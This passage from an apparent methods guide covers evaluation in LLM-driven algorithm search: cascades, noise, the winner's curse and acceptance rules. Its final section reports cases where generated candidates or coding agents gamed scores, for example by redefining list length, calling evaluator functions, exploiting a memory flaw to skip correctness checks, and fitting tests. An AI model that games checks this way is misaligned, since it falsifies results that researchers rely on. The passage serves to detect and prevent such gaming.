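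Some problems need many more generations of search than others. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) ran 32 workers per generation on 16 graphics processors to design algorithms for two radio receiver problems. On the first, which was well studied, the best error score fell from 0.677 to 0.496 by the ninth generation and did not improve in the remaining 51, although the search went on to find faster algorithms. The second had almost no earlier work to build on, and the search did not reach its best error score until generation 25. The evaluator was typically the bottleneck, and more accurate simulations took longer, which left time for fewer generations.

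Parallel work can also be less efficient. When Georgiev and colleagues raised the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound much sooner but used more language-model calls in total, probably because each thread proposes candidates before the others' results are available.

Even with a fixed number of evaluations, the researcher has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks and found that the best split depends on the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the best run length was much shorter than usual, so the later evaluations in a run of the usual length would have been more useful in new runs.

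### Evaluation cascades

An evaluation cascade puts every candidate through a check that uses few resources, and only those that pass go on to a more demanding one. The simplest initial check is whether a program runs. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* puts this first, followed by tests of correctness and then measurements of performance. Rejecting a program that cannot run is safe, because it cannot be an improvement as it stands. A check that predicts quality can save much more resources, but its predictions can be wrong.

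Suppose the full test takes an hour and a 10-second screen passes 5 per cent of candidates. Evaluation then takes an average of 10 + 0.05 × 3,600 = 190 seconds per candidate instead of 3,600, so the researcher can try about 19 times as many candidates. In 1,000 machine-hours, the researcher can screen about 18,900 candidates and fully test about 950 of them, compared with 1,000 full tests without the screen. The number of full tests hardly changes, and the gain comes from choosing better candidates for them.

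If the screen discards half of the real improvements, the gain falls to about 9.5 times. In general, let c₁ be the cost of the screen, c₂ the cost of the full test, p the share of all candidates that pass the screen, and r the share of real improvements that pass. The cascade then multiplies the number of improvements found per hour by

r × c₂ / (c₁ + p × c₂)

A screen that picks 5 per cent of candidates at random also passes 5 per cent of the improvements, so the factor is 0.95, slightly worse than having no screen. A screen helps only if it passes improvements more often than other candidates, and by enough to make up for the time it takes to run. Making the screen faster helps much less. If no improvements are lost, a 1-second screen raises the factor from 19 to only 19.9, and even a screen that took no time could not exceed r/p, which is 20 here. A stricter screen that passes 1 per cent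 of candidates could reach a factor of 78, but it would probably lose more of the improvements.

The formula leaves out the time and money spent generating proposals. If the language model takes a minute to propose each candidate and nothing overlaps, the total time per candidate is 250 seconds versus 3,660, a gain of 14.6 times instead of 19. At 84 cents each, 18,900 proposals would cost about $15,900, compared with $840 for 1,000.

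The share of improvements that pass the screen is hard to measure, because rejected candidates never get the full test. One option is to run the screen on old candidates that already have full scores and count how many of the best ones pass. This takes only 10 seconds per candidate, but old candidates may not resemble later ones, so it also helps to give a few rejected candidates the full test during the search.

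*Scaling Science* (2026) cites earlier research in which low-resource but unreliable evaluations increased the total resources needed for optimisation. It also warns that the biases of early evaluators may grow over time, because they influence which candidates the search explores next. For example, a 10-second screen would reject every method that starts slowly but does best over a full hour. The search could then never use these methods as parents for new candidates, however many of them the language model proposed.

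### A cascade in practice

A real search can save much less than a factor of 19. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports searches for programs that coordinate language-model calls on tasks such as answering questions. Each search made 80 proposals, and a full evaluation ran a program on 300 tasks. The cascade tried each program on a fifth of the tasks and fully evaluated only those that met a top-25-per-cent threshold.

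The experiments used two search frameworks and four benchmarks. The average test score was 0.695 with the cascade and 0.697 with full evaluation in one framework, and 0.701 and 0.709 in the other. The cascade needed 55 and 56 per cent as many task runs as full evaluation. The saving was limited partly because the screen alone took a fifth as many runs as the full test. More than a quarter of the programs must also have passed the screen, because if a quarter or fewer had, the cascade would have needed at most 45 per cent as many runs. Perhaps programs improved during the search and easily met a threshold based on earlier ones.

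The averages are close, but scores on individual benchmarks differ more. In the second framework, the cascade scored 0.820 against 0.884 on one benchmark and 0.792 against 0.773 on another. With only three runs per setting, some of this difference is probably chance. In the first framework, the cascade used 55 per cent of the task runs but 66 per cent of the tokens, so counting task runs overstates the computation saved. Better programs tended to use more tokens per task, so a researcher who times only the crude starting program may underestimate how much computation a search will need.

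Luo and colleagues then designed EvalAlloc, a method that separates guiding the search from choosing the final program. It runs the first ten programs on all 300 tasks to find which tasks best distinguish good programs from bad ones. It runs later programs on 60 tasks, 54 of them the same for every program. After the search, it eliminates programs in four rounds, using 30, 60, 120 and finally all 300 tasks, and keeps 30, 15, 8 and 1 of them respectively.

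EvalAlloc averaged 0.708 and 0.723 in the two frameworks, slightly higher than full evaluation, and used about half as many task runs. Without the elimination rounds, the 0.708 average fell to 0.691. A rough score was enough to guide the search, but choosing between the best programs required more evaluation.

### Predicting the result of a costly test

The screen in that experiment was part of the full test. When no part of the test is both quick to run and informative, the screen has to predict the result another way. In Janus, a language model writes the predictors, which are programs that estimate a candidate's score from equations and relevant features, such as a battery's peak temperature. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in these programs to the real scores collected so far, and favours the predictors that best identify the top candidates.

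The predictors evolve along with the candidates, partly because search can exploit a predictor that never changes. To score a new candidate, Janus combines several predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well on similar candidates. It chooses candidates for real evaluation by their predicted quality, the uncertainty of the prediction, and how much they differ from earlier candidates. It occasionally sends a candidate to real evaluation without ranking it, in case all the predictors are wrong in the same way. Only a candidate with a valid real evaluation can become a parent or count as the best so far. A bad prediction can waste an evaluation or hold back a good candidate, but Janus never uses a prediction as a candidate's final score.

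Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a baseline that evolves candidates without predictors. They ran each method three times on five design tasks and counted the real evaluations it needed to reach 99 per cent of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Baseline | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Controlling queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
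| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction, with each task weighted equally, is 59.1 per cent. The two largest reductions come from the tasks with the smallest counts, where one lucky early candidate could make a large difference. The direction of the result is more convincing than its exact size because Janus needed fewer evaluations on all five tasks.

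The quality of the predictors mattered. Screening with a more conventional predictor, fitted to numerical summaries of each program's code, did worse than the baseline without screening on four of the five tasks. When Liu and colleagues stopped Janus's predictors from evolving, its final improvement fell by 13 per cent on the network task and 34 per cent on the light task.

Janus also used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation as the baseline. Judging from its average use, it needed about 750,000 extra tokens to save eight evaluations on the light task. That is well worth it if each evaluation takes 10 hours, but probably not if each takes a minute.

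The test tasks were much smaller than the slow problems that motivate Janus. The battery task simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, without using a physical cell. The network task sent traffic through a single bottleneck for six runs of 8 simulated seconds, while the simulation that took 11 to 27 hours included 6,144 computers. The light task used a two-dimensional grid instead of a three-dimensional one. All of these evaluations should finish far sooner than the ones that take 10 hours or more. The experiment therefore measured the reduction in the number of evaluations, but did not show that Janus works when each one takes days.

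On a single test channel, cutting 82 four-day battery tests to 32 would shorten the work from 328 days to 128. But predictors may save fewer tests on real cells than on simulated ones. A simulated battery follows known equations, and a language model can write similar equations into a predictor. Real cells also differ from one another and age in ways the simulation leaves out, so predictors may be less accurate for them.

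## Measuring noise and its effect on selection

Two battery cells charged by the same method will not last exactly the same number of cycles. A laboratory that tests each method on one cell therefore ranks the methods partly by luck. How much this matters depends on how large the chance variation is relative to the real differences between candidates, and a researcher can measure both before the search begins.

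### Reliability

The researcher first scores one candidate many times. The standard deviation of those scores estimates σ, the noise of a single evaluation. The estimate has a standard error of about 24 per cent with ten repeats and about 16 per cent with twenty, which is accurate enough for planning.

The next step is to score several candidates a few times each and average each candidate's scores. These averages differ partly because the candidates differ and partly because of noise. If each average covers r scores, noise adds σ²/r to the variance of the averages. Subtracting it leaves s², where s is now the standard deviation of true quality across candidates, not the score. For example, suppose σ is 2 and twelve candidates, scored four times each, have averages with a variance of 2. Noise accounts for 4/4 = 1 of that variance, so s² = 1. If the result is zero or negative, the candidates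 are too similar to separate with this many scores.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = s² / (s² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of scores the search averages for each candidate. With s = 1 and σ = 2, reliability is 0.2 when n = 1 and 0.8 when n = 16.

Reliability depends on the candidates as well as on the evaluator. Candidates often differ widely early in a search, but later ones tend to be small variations on a good solution. This lowers s while σ stays the same, so an evaluator that worked well at the start may hardly separate the later candidates. Researchers should therefore measure s on candidates like those the search will compare, and again when progress slows.

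Repeats also have to vary the test problems, because a fixed set hides the variation that comes from which problems were chosen, just as a fixed random seed hides the variation between seeds. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, scored one instruction for a small language model three times on the same 600 school mathematics problems. The results were 62.3, 63.7 and 63.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Drawing a different set of problems would typically move the score by about 2 points with 600 problems and about 12 points with 16.

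### The winner's curse

A candidate can get a very good score by being good, lucky, or both. The best-scoring candidate is therefore usually worse than its score indicates, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Suppose that true quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, with s = 1 and σ = 2 as before. Single scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring candidate appears to be about 4.0 better than average. Reliability is 0.2, so only a fifth of that advantage is real, and the candidate is actually about 0.8 better than average. If the researcher scores every candidate 16 times and averages the results, the top candidate appears to be about 2.0 better than average and is actually about 1.6 better.

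However, the second search uses 256 evaluations, while the first uses only 16. The researcher could also use 256 evaluations to score more candidates. The table shows the same model's results for different ways of dividing these evaluations.

| Candidates | Scores for each | Reliability | Best candidate's apparent advantage | Its real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
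| 128 | 2 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The real advantage equals s times the square root of the reliability times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. This maximum grows slowly, from 1.77 for 16 candidates to 2.83 for 256. Here it is better to score somewhat fewer candidates and repeat the scoring, but the best division depends on the noise. With σ = 0.5, 256 candidates with one score each give a real advantage of 2.5, while 16 candidates with 16 scores each give less than 1.8. The best division also depends on the cost of proposals. At the 84 cents per candidate of the game-playing search described earlier, 256 proposals cost $215 and 32 cost $27.

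A researcher can score every candidate once or twice and use the remaining evaluations on the highest-scoring ones, as EvalAlloc does in its elimination rounds. Google Cloud explains that AlphaEvolve's search tries to maximize aggregate scores that the evaluator has already calculated, so a researcher who wants averages has to compute them inside the evaluator.

Extra scoring at the end cannot recover a good candidate that the search has already dropped. In *OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026), language models revised game-playing programs five times. Each intermediate program played three games, and the selected one then played 50 games in each of three test conditions. A program that wins half its games has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. Among five such programs, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 49 per cent. Fifty games measure a win rate with a standard error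 of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to expose an average program with a lucky record. But a better program that lost one of its three games may already have been dropped.

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) found a winner's curse when evolving pipelines of small language models that write and repair code. Scoring each pipeline once inflated results by 5 to 7 per cent and favoured lucky pipelines, so McAndrews ran the final champion five times on all 164 problems of a standard benchmark. It solved 98.2 problems on average, while a simple hand-designed pipeline solved 94.0. The standard deviations between runs were 3.4 and 2.7, so the difference of 4.2 has a standard error of about 1.9, and McAndrews does not claim a clear gain.

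### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse inside complete search loops, where the candidates were instructions that tell a language model how to do a task. In most runs, the model that did the task also wrote the new instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting customer messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

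In each generation, the model was given the incumbent, which is the instruction the loop currently builds on, and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, the same items in every generation, and replaced the incumbent with the best version if that version scored higher. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. To estimate true quality, they also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used.

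Their selection model writes the measured gain of candidate k over the incumbent as

measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

where Δₖ is the true gain, c is an error that all candidates in the generation share and ηₖ is the candidate's own error. The shared error arises because every candidate faces the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, all four candidates look better than they are. This cannot change which candidate ranks first, but it can change whether that candidate replaces the incumbent. The reliability of the ranking therefore depends only on the spread of Δₖ and the spread of ηₖ.

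The acceptance step also adds bias. Suppose a candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by e, and the measured gain has a standard deviation of e. The loop accepts the candidate only if noise raises the measured gain by more than e. In those cases the noise adds 1.53e on average, so the loop records an average gain of about half of e when it has lost e.

This matters because most proposals were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. To test the model of selection, Hu and Tang chose winners on small samples of items and checked them on other items. With 16 items, the winner's real advantage over the average of its generation was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured advantage. The model predicted these ratios with an average error of 0.03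 to 0.06, depending on the assumed distribution of true gains.

They then fixed their hypotheses in writing and ran a new study, with eight runs for each combination of task, model size and rule. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance after 20 generations, in percentage points. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Real gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
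|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the measured scores of the loops with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, although the instructions became slightly worse. Larger selection sets clearly improved the real result on TREC, but the increase on GSM8K was within the noise. There was little improvement to find on Banking77, since even the loops with 256 items gained nothing.

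A newer model that started from a good instruction had the same problem. Over eight runs with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points.

An audit set partly corrects the reported gain but does not improve the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 items that selection had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 items. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming a gain of a few points takes several hundred audit items.

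Hu and Tang used two existing programs for improving instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2, to compare better scoring with more search. GEPA generates candidates until it has used its evaluation budget. With 2,250 evaluation calls on TREC, it collected 91 candidates when it scored them on 16 items and 9 when it scored them on 256. The real gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points, so the extra search made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same pool of 16 proposed instructions with either set size, and the larger set raised its real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small set therefore does less harm if the search uses the saved evaluations to try more candidates. The reported gain is still unreliable, since GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 45 points with 16 items.

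### Stricter acceptance rules

If most proposals are harmful, it seems a loop should require more evidence before it replaces the incumbent. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules in their main study. The first was McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the two instructions give different results and checks whether the wins are too one-sided for chance. The second chose a winner on half the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third, a Bayesian rule, used earlier runs to estimate how much rewrites usually help or harm, and accepted a candidate only if its expected true gain was positive.

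None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.3 to +0.1. The split-half rule ended 1.6 points below, which could be due to chance. On TREC, McNemar's test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. With the smaller model, it accepted only two changes in eight runs, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance, so it rejected most of the large early improvements.

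The result is surprising because stricter rules did help with single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew new items for each decision, greedy acceptance with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. In a whole run, however, the loop reuses the same items. An incumbent accepted partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score, so greedy acceptance becomes stricter without any change to the rule.

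The data fit this explanation. With 16 items, changes accepted after the first overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, while the model for new items predicts 9.7. Hu and Tang do not claim to have isolated the cause. All their candidates were instructions, so the stricter rules may still help with other kinds, such as programs.

### Stored and re-scored incumbents

A loop can store the incumbent's score, as program databases do, or re-score the incumbent each time it is compared with a new candidate. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares the two. A stored score can only rise, because a candidate replaces the incumbent only by beating it. One lucky score can block better candidates for a long time. Re-scoring discards the lucky score at the next comparison, but it lets a worse candidate replace a better incumbent whenever the new scores favour it.

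Li tried both methods on online bin packing, where a program, here written by a language model, places each arriving item in a bin without knowing what comes next. A program's score was a lower bound on the number of bins needed divided by the number it used, so the highest possible score was 1. Each evaluation averaged the program's scores on 1, 4, 16 or 64 problem instances, and Li treated the average over all 200 as its true quality.

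With one instance per evaluation, the stored score of the final program was 0.0151 too high, about three times the improvement in true quality from using 64 instances instead of one. With 64 instances, the stored score was only 0.0015 too high. Inflated scores also nearly stopped the search. In the second half of the runs with one instance, the loops that used stored scores accepted no candidates, while those that re-scored the incumbent accepted 7.8 on average.

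The true quality of the programs differed much less. Li found no clear advantage for either method when both used the same number of evaluations, whereas in simulations storing scores was better at every budget. A plausible reason is that the re-scoring loop ran both programs on the same instances, so a hard instance lowered both scores. Li did not test this directly. The difference between two programs' scores then had a standard deviation of 0.0062 per instance, compared with 0.0116 when they ran on different instances. Without this pairing, a comparison needs about 3.5 times as many instances to be equally precise.

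A stored score can thus be good enough to guide a search, but a researcher should score the final candidates again and report the new scores as the result.

### Why noise acts like a temperature

A loop that re-scores its incumbent moves to worse candidates more often when its scores are noisier, much as a physical system moves into high-energy states more often when it is hotter. Suppose the noise in one evaluation has a standard deviation of σ. The noise in the difference between two scores is then √2 × σ, so a candidate that is worse than the incumbent by σ still scores better 24 per cent of the time. A candidate that is worse by 3σ scores better less than 2 per cent of the time.

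Li works out what this means for a long search. For a small true difference Δ, the chance of accepting the candidate is close to one half plus a constant times Δ. With normal noise the constant is 1/(2√π σ), and four times this constant is

β = 2/(√π σ) ≈ 1.13/σ

In the long run, selection multiplies how often the loop visits a candidate of quality f by a factor proportional to e^(βf), compared with mutation alone. The same formula appears in physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. If one candidate is better than another by σ, selection multiplies its frequency relative to the other by about 3.1. If the noise doubles, the factor for the same difference in quality falls to about 1.8.

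As a result, the search stops improving at a level that depends on the noise. If mutation without selection would give normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1, the search levels off at an average of β above that distribution's mean, or about 0.56 for σ = 2. Averaging 16 scores cuts σ to 0.5 and raises the level to about 2.3. Running the noisier loop for longer would not help once it had reached its level.

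The derivation assumes small changes and a form of mutation that is reversible, which means that in the long run it makes each change as often as the opposite one. Nobody knows whether edits by language models satisfy this. Li therefore measured what mutation does without selection, predicted the level a search would reach, and recorded each prediction before launching the search. The main results were as follows:

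- Using more instances per evaluation raised the level in six of seven settings. As Li notes, any theory of selection under noise predicts this.
- The predicted levels were wrong on bin packing. When the language model edited the existing program, all 16 predictions were too high, and the searches achieved 62 to 88 per cent of the predicted gain. When it wrote new programs, seven of eight predictions were too low.
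- Li then predicted that searches would fall further short when new programs resembled their parents more closely in quality. Two new settings confirmed the direction. The predicted size passed the registered test in both, but failed in one when Li corrected an error in the analysis.
- The same relation failed in a second domain, the improvement of instructions. Search exceeded the predicted level in both settings, and by more in the setting where new candidates resembled their parents more.

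Slow convergence does not fully explain the errors on bin packing. In two settings with small edits, Li started searches from a program better than the predicted level. If the prediction had been right and the searches merely slow, they should have stayed near that level, but in all four cases Li tested, they fell clearly below it within 300 steps. Searches from different starting programs had not reached a common level by then, so it is unclear whether these loops have the long-run level that the theory describes. The comparison with temperature is a good guide to the direction in which noise pushes a search, but it does not yet predict the result.

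### Timing a program

Evaluators usually leave warm-up runs out of a timing because the first run is often slow while the computer compiles code and loads data into fast memory. This is right for code that will run millions of times, but if users will restart the program for each use, the slow first run is part of the performance being measured.

The remaining runs still vary, and the errors are lopsided because an interruption can add a lot of time, but nothing can make a program much faster than its normal speed. The median is therefore often steadier than the mean. The fastest time is often steady too, but it falls as the number of runs increases, so a researcher who uses it needs to run every candidate the same number of times.

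The order of the runs also matters. Suppose a processor heats up and slows by 1 per cent over 20 runs. If the researcher runs program A ten times and then program B ten times, B will appear about 0.5 per cent slower even if the programs are identical. Alternating them reduces this error to about 0.05 per cent, and reversing the order in every second pair (A, B, B, A) cancels a steady drift completely. The researcher can then measure the noise as the spread of the differences within each pair. Pairing the runs has the same benefit as running two bin-packing programs on the same instances.

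A change in how runs are timed can shift a score by more than the improvements being tested. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. The *modded nanogpt* page, which lists the records, gives one record as 2.933 minutes and then as 2.997 minutes after a re-timing under updated rules, a difference of almost 4 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists later engineering improvements worth 1 and 1.5 seconds. A contestant who compared a new time with one from before the re-timing could miss such an improvement.

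### Random seeds in training

Training the same program with different random seeds gives slightly different results, because the seed sets the model's initial weights and often the order of the training data. To measure this noise, the researcher trains the program with several seeds.

To account for noise, the speedrun requires contestants to submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss is at most 3.28 (loss measures prediction error, so lower is better). With five runs, the average has to be about 1.7 standard deviations below 3.28, while with twenty runs 0.6 is enough. A contestant can therefore train for longer to get a safe margin, or do more runs and keep the training short. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, another contest in training small models, also sets a minimum improvement. According to its page on *record submissions*, a new record must improve the loss by at least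 0.005 nats, a unit of loss, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01.

Automated research on training often has no such rule. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a popular design in which an agent edits a training script of about 630 lines and runs hundreds of experiments unattended. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the basic version, which trains once with each change and keeps the change if the result improves.

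*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports the noise for a loop of this kind with a five-minute training budget. The agent repeated runs of earlier versions and estimated a noise floor of 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Later improvements fell within that range, and the agent then began to repeat runs before trusting a gain.

The number of runs that such a gain needs follows from a short calculation. If both versions get n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To reach p < 0.01, the measured gain has to exceed 2.33 standard errors. To reach it four times out of five, the true gain δ has to be about 3.17 standard errors. Solving for n gives

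n ≈ 20 × (σ/δ)²

If the standard deviation of one run is 0.0004, detecting a gain of 0.0004 takes about 20 runs of each version, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of total training. Detecting a gain of 0.0002 takes 80 runs of each and more than 13 hours. For a gain of 0.001, the formula gives about four runs of each, but a few more are needed in practice because so few runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the noise floor of 0.0004 is instead two standard deviations, detecting a gain of 0.0004 takes only about five runs of each version.

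A single run of each version is far from enough to compare them. A change that improves the true result by one standard deviation will look worse 24 per cent of the time, and an equally harmful change will look better just as often. Hundreds of experiments make the winner's curse severe. If 300 changes all have no effect, the best of them will still appear to improve on the incumbent's true level by about 2.9 standard deviations, or 0.0012 bits per byte, which is three times the gain that needs 20 runs to confirm.

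If the loop applies a significance test to every change, about three of the 300 useless changes will still pass at p < 0.01. The researcher should choose the finalists first, then retrain them with new seeds and average only the new runs. Lucky seeds in the selection runs then can't inflate the average, though it may still contain systematic error.

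## Testing whether search can game the score

Green fluorescent protein makes some jellyfish glow, and small changes to its chain of amino acids can make it brighter or dimmer. Liu and colleagues trained a program on chains close to the natural one to predict brightness, then used its predictions as the score in a search over a much wider range of chains. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted brightness of the selected chains rose to about 5.6, while their measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

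A search games a score when it raises the score without improving the target. Many researchers call this reward hacking, but it doesn't require intent. The predictor had little information about unfamiliar chains, so it probably rated some too high and others too low. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring chains will tend to keep those the predictor overrates.

### How gaming differs from noise

The winner's curse also comes from selecting favourable errors, but those errors change each time the evaluator scores the candidate. A fixed predictor makes the same error whenever it scores the same chain. This error is part of b in the score equation, so scoring the chain a thousand times would give 5.6 every time.

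If noise is normally distributed, the amount it adds to the best candidate's score grows slowly as the search tries more candidates, but gaming can appear suddenly. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw that adds more to the score than any real improvement could. A search of 100 candidates then has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of these, rising to 63 per cent with 1,000 candidates and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. Such a candidate gets the top score, becomes a parent and can pass the exploit on. A short trial without gaming is therefore weak evidence that a long search will be free of it.

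A more capable language model may have a similar effect. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested a search system called Vesper, in which a separate agent inspects each scored candidate for gaming. This agent flagged 7.8 per cent of candidates in one set-up and 16.6 per cent in another when a stronger OpenAI model wrote them, and none when a cheaper model did. The comparison covers two models on one problem, with two runs per set-up, so it only suggests a trend.

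### The evaluator's code and surroundings

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but its candidates can still interfere with how that function works. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They found that gaming was a frequent problem. One mathematician said the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The evaluator accepted the redefined length without checking that the object was an ordinary list.

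The evaluator can avoid this by accepting only plain data. If a candidate writes its coordinates to a text file, the evaluator can read the numbers into its own list and count the entries itself. But other gaps may remain, and another participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

A candidate can also raise its score by using information it should not have. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, ran searches on CloudCast, a task in which a program plans data transfers between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. When they read the candidates, they found some that used the evaluator's functions to compare plans and pick the best. The scoring did not check whether a program used only the information in the task. Such a program may be unable to plan a real transfer, because the evaluator would not be available.

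The best genuine CloudCast programs levelled off at a score of about 0.01, while gamed ones typically exceeded 0.015. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars, so these scores correspond to costs of about $99 and $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded every result above 0.015. This cutoff removes the typical gamed program, but it would also remove a genuine program that scored above 0.015 and miss a gamed one that scored 0.012.

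In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an automated system for writing GPU kernels (programs that run on graphics processors), had made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon reran some of the kernels and disputed the results. One reported that a kernel with a large claimed speed-up was about three times slower than the standard code. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The company strengthened its evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

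Running the candidate separately from the evaluator closes many of these gaps. The candidate should get only the inputs, with no access to the evaluator's code, the expected answers or memory used by earlier runs. A timing evaluator should measure time from outside the candidate and check the output of the same run it timed.

### Test cases

A program can pass every test by fitting the tests instead of solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studies this in the training of coding agents, which are language models that edit software on their own. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, gave agents real software faults to fix and scored each fix by whether it passed the project's tests. An automated review found signs of fitting to visible tests in 30 per cent of attempts.

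Attempts that fitted to the tests passed 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. Fitting to the tests may have been a poor strategy, or the agents may have used it mostly on faults they could not fix. Because the agents chose when to use it, we cannot tell from these figures which explanation is right.

In all such cases, the score does not check what the program does on other inputs. Hidden tests help, but a loop that keeps selecting on the same hidden tests will eventually fit those too, as Hu and Tang's loops did with 16 items. The evaluator can instead draw new tests for each generation, which makes stored answers useless. It should then rescore the current best candidate on the same tests as the new candidates.

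Faulty tests can also favour gaming. The Qwen team found tests that checked something unrelated to the task, and others that required a spelling mistake in the output. If a correct fix fails because it lacks the misspelling and a program written to match the test passes, the search will discard the correct fix and build on the other program.

### Tolerances and numerical checks

When an evaluator tolerates small violations of a constraint, a search can move its candidates to the edge of what the evaluator accepts. Candidates can violate the constraint by much more if the evaluator checks it only at separate points, because the violations can fall between them, as in the cheating Georgiev and colleagues reported.

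Using more points may not limit the error. If the points are a distance h apart, the function c × x(x − h) is zero at the two points 0 and h and falls to −ch²/4 halfway between them. Halving h makes this dip four times shallower, but the search can restore it by choosing a candidate with a c four times as large, and it can make a similar adjustment for any fixed spacing.

Limiting how steep the function can be solves the problem. If the tested points are h apart, every point between them is within h/2 of a tested point. If the slope also never exceeds L in either direction, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest tested point. With L = 10 and h = 0.01, this is 0.05, so requiring a value of at least 0.05 at every tested point proves that the function is never negative on the tested interval. The limit on the slope has to come from the form of the candidate, for example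 from straight segments whose slopes the evaluator can calculate. Estimating the slope at sample points isn't enough, because the function could be steeper between them.

### The gap between proxy and target

In the protein example, the search could mislead even if the software ran exactly as intended, because the score relied on a prediction of the protein's brightness, and that prediction stopped matching its actual brightness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The robot could earn the reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

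A proxy can agree well with the target on ordinary candidates but fail on those a search produces. For example, a predictor that ranks a thousand known proteins almost perfectly may still be inaccurate on amino acid chains unlike any of them, and a search that uses a fixed predictor may reach such chains. The researcher therefore needs to measure the target on candidates from different stages of the search. If the proxy score keeps rising while the target levels off or falls, the search has gone beyond the range in which the proxy is useful.

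The search can stay close to the training data, but this rules out any better candidates farther away. Alternatively, new measurements can update the predictor as the search moves, as in Janus. Either way, real measurements should decide which candidate is best.

### Worthless candidates and a trial search

Researchers can start testing for gaming before the search by submitting candidates that deserve the lowest score and checking that they get it. These can include an empty answer, an answer of the wrong type, a constant, the starting program with its main step removed, and an answer whose entries are NaN ("not a number"). The NaN case matters because comparisons with NaN usually come out false, so an evaluator that rejects a packing "if the overlap is greater than the limit" will accept one whose overlap is NaN.

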